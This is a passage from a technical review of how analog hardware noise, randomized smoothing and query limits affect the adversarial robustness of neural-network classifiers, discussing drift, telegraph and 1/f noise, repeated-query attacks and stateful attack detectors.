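An averaged classifier can have a guarantee of this kind and still be as easy to fool as the noiseless one. This happens, for example, when depolarizing noise acts just before the final measurement and a random state is equally likely to produce any class. The noise then moves every class's average score towards the same value by the same proportion. The highest score stays highest, so the averaged classifier gives the same labels as the noiseless one.

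Noise that acts earlier, or during training, can still change the labels. *Decoherence as Defence and the Magnitude of Noise Regularisation* (2026) tested this with a small simulated quantum network that detects intrusions into computer networks. The simulation calculates the average output exactly, so the attacker's gradients contained no randomness. In one test, PGD lowered the noiseless network's accuracy from 89.5% to 79.0%, while the noisy network's accuracy under attack was 85.2%. The noise lowered accuracy on normal data by about one point. The noisy network's advantage persisted under a stronger attack in seven repetitions. A real quantum computer returns random samples instead of exact averages, and the paper leaves an EOT attack on real hardware to future work.

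### Random defenses with fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues asked whether random defenses need their randomness. They made deterministic copies of three CIFAR-10 defenses by reusing the same random numbers for every input, then attacked both versions with PGD.

For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each vote used about five noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining several answers, not from the noise being unpredictable. Five fixed draws seem to approximate the averaged classifier well enough to keep its robustness against this attack, though the certificate no longer applies.

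The second defense, EBM-Def, purifies an image by adding noise and then adjusting the image to look more like the training data. Holding the noise fixed made almost no difference, but this defense may not have been very robust to begin with. Hill and colleagues measured its accuracy at only 12.55% under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, even though the attack did not account for the purification step.

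The third was DiffPure, which uses diffusion-based purification. Under attack, it was 88% accurate with new noise each time and 67% accurate with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and with three patterns it matched the original. Lucas and colleagues therefore attribute most of DiffPure's robustness to the way it removes noise from the image.

Results from later studies of diffusion-based purification differ. Yuezhang and Wei measured only 23.7% accuracy with fixed randomness on CIFAR-10. One likely reason for the difference is that Lucas and colleagues used a weaker attack. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, DiffPure's accuracy was 69.04% under PGD with one gradient per step and 55.96% when the attack averaged ten gradients per step.

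Another possible reason is that the copy of DiffPure was not fully deterministic. Lucas and colleagues describe fixing the noise that DiffPure adds at the start, and treat the rest of the process as deterministic. But *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* explains that such purification usually adds more random noise while it cleans the image. When the attacker knew only the initial noise, a version with noise at both stages kept much of its robustness, while a version with noise only at the start lost almost all of it.

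A network with one fixed noise pattern is deterministic, but it still differs from the averaged network. In the thin-region example, one fixed draw only moves the region, so an attacker can still find it, whereas a vote over many draws removes it. Low accuracy with fixed noise therefore does not prove that the averaged network is easy to fool. The amount of noise also matters. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purification with little noise was easy to attack, while a lot of noise made the reconstructions inaccurate.

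Fixed randomness also makes a defense easier to test. Lucas and colleagues compared PGD with a search that tries every point on a grid extending in one to six directions from an image. They tested both on a network that keeps only its strongest neurons active. One run of PGD found 63% of the images that any of their methods showed to be vulnerable, and the grid search found 95%. The figures were 92% and 98% on an undefended network, so the defense had mainly made the gradients less useful. A grid with nine values in each of six directions has 531,441 points, and a noisy chip would need several runs at each.

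### Submitting the same input repeatedly

Randomness can also help an attacker who needs only one mistake. If a network classifies an input correctly with probability p on each independent run, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which is 0.37 for p = 0.99 and N = 100. The attacker can resubmit the same input until the network mislabels it, without calculating gradients or knowing anything about the noise. This doesn't work against a deterministic network, which gives the same answer every time.

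Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. To measure it, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and calculated how often at least one of several votes would be wrong. Randomized smoothing was less robust than its deterministic copy at every vote size they tried, including 100 copies.

The effect of repeated runs depends on how errors are distributed across images. If every image has a 1% chance of a wrong label on each run, 63% of images will be misclassified at least once in 100 runs. If 1% of images are always wrong and the rest are always right, accuracy on a single run is still 99%, but repetition has no effect. Read noise would usually produce something in between, with labels changing mostly for images near a decision boundary.

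A designer can reduce this risk by averaging several runs before the chip answers. If each run is correct with probability p = 0.99, a majority vote over three independent runs is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the probability of 100 correct answers in a row rises from 0.37 to 0.97. But averaging also removes much of the unpredictability, so the defense then depends mostly on how robust the averaged network is.

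Despite their advice against randomness, Lucas and colleagues accept that it can hinder attackers who only query the model.

### Noise that hides small changes

Noise in a hidden layer can be larger than the effect of an adversarial change on that layer. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), Dapello, Feather and colleagues studied this in image and speech networks that had noise in an early stage. They recorded that stage's activity many times for clean and adversarial versions of the same input, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. The smaller the adversarial change, the more the two sets of activity overlapped and the worse the classifier did.

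Averaging lets an attacker measure such a small change but does not make its effect any larger. Suppose a change to the input shifts a layer's activity by a tenth of the standard deviation of its Gaussian noise. An attacker can easily detect the shift by averaging a few thousand runs. But on any one run, the clean and altered inputs produce such similar activity that the probability of any label differs by at most 4 percentage points. If the right label had a probability of 90%, it still has at least 86%, whatever the later layers do. This protection therefore survives averaging for the same reason that a smoothing certificate does.

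It works only for changes that are small compared with the noise. Dapello and colleagues found that more noise hides larger changes but also makes different classes overlap, which lowers accuracy on normal inputs. Their speech network was most robust at a medium noise level. Their image networks added noise after fixed filters modeled on the visual cortex. They note that earlier work found a weaker effect with ordinary convolutional filters, which are closer to what an analog chip would normally run.

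### Networks trained with noise

Part of the benefit comes from training with noise. The speech network that Dapello and colleagues trained this way was more robust than an ordinary one even when they switched the noise off for the attack and the test. Leaving the noise on made the network more robust still, even though the attack averaged eight gradients at each step.

Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023), in *May the Noise be with you*, propose using noise only during training. They add Gaussian noise to the first layer, use a formula to estimate how it spreads through the network, and train the network so that the right class is likely to score highest despite the noise. Under PGD attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the noise removed, networks trained with more noise were more robust, but the MNIST networks were also less accurate on normal images.

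The resulting network is not the averaged network as defined above, although Arous and colleagues call it the expectation of the noisy one. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input is 0 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, its average output is about 0.4σ, whereas removing the noise gives 0. The results therefore show that training with noise can produce a robust deterministic network, but do not show that the average of a noisy chip's answers would be equally robust.

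When Arous and colleagues left the noise on during use, an attacker could use their formula to account for the noise without sampling. A single-step attack based on the formula made one noisy MNIST network almost as vulnerable as an unprotected one. An attacker with a good enough model of the noise may therefore not need to average many runs.

A later study, *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), obtained better results with noise left on. It added noise to one layer of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. The noise was strongest in the directions in which adversarial changes had moved that layer's activity. The network was then attacked with AutoPGD, an automated version of PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 10% of the brightness range. Under this attack, the network was 54% accurate with this noise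 and 26% accurate with equally strong noise spread evenly over all directions.

Shaping the noise helped much less against the Square attack, and stronger noise lowered accuracy on normal images. Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over the noise in their methods, so a stronger attack might remove some of the gain. Even if the gain is real, designers of analog chips could not easily reproduce it, because the directions of read noise depend on the devices and the stored weights.

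## How analog noise changes over time, and limits on queries

Averaging works less well than the square-root law predicts when errors are correlated or the network changes over time. Measurements on memory devices show both conditions, but they hinder an attacker less than one might expect. How often an attacker can repeat a query depends mainly on who has the chip.

### Telegraph noise and 1/f noise

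Random telegraph noise arises when a defect near the current's path traps an electron and later releases it, making the current jump between two levels. In *Analysis of random telegraph noise in resistive memories*, Vasileiadis, Mavropoulis and colleagues (2025) measured these jumps in a silicon nitride cell and found a corner frequency of 985 hertz. This means that the correlation between two readings falls to 37% when they are 0.16 milliseconds apart.

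A chip that classifies 10,000 images a second would read such a cell every 0.1 milliseconds. Successive readings would have a correlation of about 0.54, so an attacker would need about 3.3 times as many readings as with independent noise. Telegraph noise of this speed therefore makes averaging slower but does not prevent it.

Slower changes are harder to average out. The current in some silicon nitride cells also wandered up and down because the conducting filament was unstable, and Vasileiadis and colleagues had to filter this out before timing the jumps. The size of the noise also depends on the stored value. *Committee machines* reports that, among eight measured resistance states in a tantalum oxide device, those with higher resistance fluctuated more.

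Noise in phase-change memory is mostly 1/f noise. In pure 1/f noise, every tenfold range of frequencies contributes the same variance. There are about 11 such ranges between a million cycles a second and one cycle a day. Averaging for one second removes most of the variance in the six ranges above one cycle a second but leaves the variance in the other five, which is about 45% of the total. Averaging for ten seconds removes most of the variance in only one more range. Joshi and colleagues found that the noise in their devices followed 1/f^1.21, which puts even more of the variance at low frequencies.

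Antolini, Franchi Scarselli and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization and Programming Algorithm of Phase Change Memory Cells*, tested averaging on 5,120 cells. Starting about 12 hours after programming, they measured each cell every five minutes for almost 16 hours. They then repeated the experiment, averaging up to eight readings spread over each five-minute interval. Averaging eight independent readings would have reduced the noise to 35% of its original level, but the noise fell only slightly. They attribute this to its being 1/f noise.

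### How correlation limits averaging

Suppose that each reading has variance σ² and that any two readings have correlation r. The variance of the mean of n readings is then

σ² · (r + (1 − r)/n)

which never falls below rσ². With r = 0.1 and 100 readings, it is 0.109σ². With a million readings it is still slightly above 0.1σ², so the attacker learns no more than from ten independent readings.

This formula assumes that readings are equally correlated however far apart they are, as if each contained the same random offset plus independent noise. In practice, the correlation fades as the time between readings grows. It fades quickly for telegraph noise, so the mean converges if the attacker measures for long enough. For 1/f noise, it fades so slowly that the limit is a fair approximation over any practical period.

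The limit matters to an engineer who wants the value originally stored in a cell. For an attacker, a shared offset is like an error in programming the cell, because it is part of how the chip behaves during the attack. If slow noise raises a column's current from 4.1 to 4.13 microamperes for the next hour, an attacker who finishes within the hour needs 4.13. The eight readings in each of Antolini and colleagues' five-minute intervals must have shared most of their error, so those cells would have been nearly constant during a five-minute attack.

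Slow noise may still protect the network if time passes between building an adversarial input and using it. By then the offset has changed, so the input has to fool a slightly different network. The change may not matter much, since inputs built on a statistical model of IBM's chip also worked on the chip itself.

Nobody appears to have measured how long an adversarial input built on an analog chip keeps working. Lammie and colleagues came closest by simulating their CIFAR-10 network immediately after programming, a day later and a week later. Its accuracy on normal images fell from 87.06% to 83.71% and then 80.87%, while attacks tended to succeed less often as the weights drifted. Lammie and colleagues do not report building adversarial inputs at one time and testing them at another.

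### Drift

Drift is fastest just after programming. Joshi and colleagues measured an average drift exponent of about 0.06 in their phase-change devices. With this exponent, a device loses 13% of its conductance between one and eleven minutes after programming, but only 0.04% during a ten-minute attack that starts a day after programming. A chip therefore changes much during a short attack only if it was programmed recently.

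Over longer periods, drift can make a network useless unless the chip corrects for it. Joshi and colleagues wrote the 361,722 weights of an image classifier to phase-change devices and read them back repeatedly over a day. Without correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell within about 1,000 seconds from 93.75% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025) simulated a spacecraft's control network on phase-change memory and found that 24 hours of drift made the network's performance 1.4 to 1.6 times worse.

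A simple correction is to measure the total current through some of the columns from time to time and scale the outputs to make up for the loss. This kept Joshi and colleagues' classifier above 92.6% accuracy for the whole day. Recalibrating each column with a sample of training images kept it above 93.5%. These corrections also make the chip a more constant target, although they cannot completely undo the random fluctuations of individual devices.

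### Recent work on changing and correlated errors

*Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) simulates the telegraph noise jumps in hafnium oxide devices as Gaussian noise that changes every 10 nanoseconds. In the silicon nitride cell of Vasileiadis and colleagues, the noise stayed correlated for about 16,000 times as long. IBM's chip model also draws independent read noise for each pass through the network. These simplifications may be good enough for predicting accuracy, but testing averaging on such a model would make the attack look easier than it is on a device with slow noise.

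*ASSERT* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead includes telegraph noise in a set of weight errors that stays fixed while the chip generates an image. In this model, only the output noise changes with each multiplication. Its predicted errors closely matched measurements from 100 flash-memory chips, but the published comparison covers the sizes of the errors, not how quickly they change.

Feng and colleagues used the model to simulate image generators, which run the same network many times to turn random noise into a picture. They measured quality with FID, a score that is lower for more realistic images. The table shows the scores for generators trained on CIFAR-10.

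| Runs of the network | No hardware errors | Hardware errors | Hardware errors, with added randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.18 | 16.28 | 7.44 |
| 100 | 5.39 | 33.53 | 5.90 |
| 1,000 | 4.12 | 182.61 | 80.39 |

More runs improved the images on perfect hardware but made them much worse on faulty hardware, because the fixed errors added up. Adding randomness, mainly in the early steps, helped considerably. Feng and colleagues think the randomness makes the errors at different steps less alike, but they did not measure this directly.

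The amount of noise also varies with temperature and the hardware's age, and networks trained for one noise level do worse at others, as Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*. They varied the noise level during training and tested the networks in simulation over a wide range of levels. Their score compares a network's accuracy over the whole range with the best that training for each level separately could achieve. Varying the noise raised this score from 72.3% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 38.5% to 89.9% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images.

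These tests did not involve adversarial examples, but changes in the noise level also matter to an attacker because they change the averaged network. For example, if a ReLU receives only noise, 10% more noise raises its average output by 10%. Averages collected from a cool chip could therefore be slightly wrong once the chip warms up.

### Quieter and more stable devices

Engineers are trying to reduce noise and drift because both make networks less accurate. Antolini and colleagues' 2025 review describes a phase-change prototype that computes with ratios of conductances, so much of the drift cancels. Drift reduced its performance by less than 1% after 24 hours at 85 °C. Another prototype stores each weight as the difference between two conductances, and its multiplications were still accurate to more than 5 bits after a day at 180 °C.

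Read noise could shrink much further. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2026) reports read noise of at most about 0.0014% of the maximum conductance in 3,000 molecular memristors. The paper contrasts them with ordinary oxide devices, where telegraph noise often limits precision to less than 4 to 6 bits. By the square-root law, an attacker would need about two million independent readings to average 2% noise down to 0.0014%. A single reading from a chip made of molecular devices would be that precise if the memory were the only source of noise.

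### Limits on use

Chari and colleagues proposed limiting how many times a cryptographic device uses a key. If an attack needs 100,000 traces and the device changes its key after 10,000 operations, the attacker never collects enough traces for any one key. Noise makes this limit more effective by raising the number of traces an attack needs.

Query limits are harder to apply to a classifier because it has no key to replace. Rewriting the weights would change the programming errors but not the underlying network, so some adversarial inputs would probably still work. The limit also has to allow for normal use. A camera that classifies ten images a second makes 864,000 queries a day, close to the million that the most query-intensive label attacks on noisy networks needed.

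An online service can set a lower limit for each customer, and noise could make that limit more useful. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, noise raised the average number of queries needed for a successful attack from 115 to as many as 3,539. A limit of 1,000 queries would do little to protect the network without noise but could stop many attacks on the noisy one. Researchers often limit attackers to a fixed number of queries in tests on digital networks, but no published study appears to have tested such a limit on an analog chip.

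### Detecting similar queries

A service can also look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) explain in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that attacks using only labels often need tens of thousands of very similar queries. One early detector compares the queries from each account. Another, Blacklight, reduces every query to a set of short fingerprints and compares them with those of past queries from all users. If the service finds an attack, it can ban the account or report it to the authorities.

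An attacker who sends the same image many times to average out noise should be especially easy to detect. But honest customers also send similar images. A fixed security camera, for example, produces long series of nearly identical frames. A detector that flags only the closest matches raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

Earlier detectors have not held up well against attackers who adapt to them. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight themselves and cite several other attacks that evaded it or similar systems. Their own detector adds a second check, which looks for patterns in the network's scores over time. Such patterns appear during an attack because each query depends on earlier answers, but they should not appear with ordinary camera frames. The detector found every attack in their main tests and raised false alarms on at most 6% of harmless series of queries. An existing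 detector found 97% of the attacks but had a false-alarm rate of 42%. The new detector also withstood an attack designed to evade detection.

Even a 6% false-alarm rate could be too high for a large service. If one series in 1,000 came from an attacker, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for every real attack. Lee and colleagues tested their own defense, and given Blacklight's history, it seems wise to wait for other researchers to attack the new defense before relying on it.

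### Attackers who have the chip

Limits and detectors work only if the service can see the queries and refuse to answer them. Many analog chips are meant for devices that work without an online service. Antolini and colleagues' review includes uses such as sensors that monitor bridges and, in future, the human body. Only the owner of such a device sees what it classifies, and the device has no record of other users' queries to compare with its own.

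A manufacturer could build a query counter into the chip, but its limit would have to cover the device's whole working life. A camera that processes ten images a second makes about 315 million queries a year, so a limit high enough for even one year of normal use would also allow hundreds of attacks of a million queries each.
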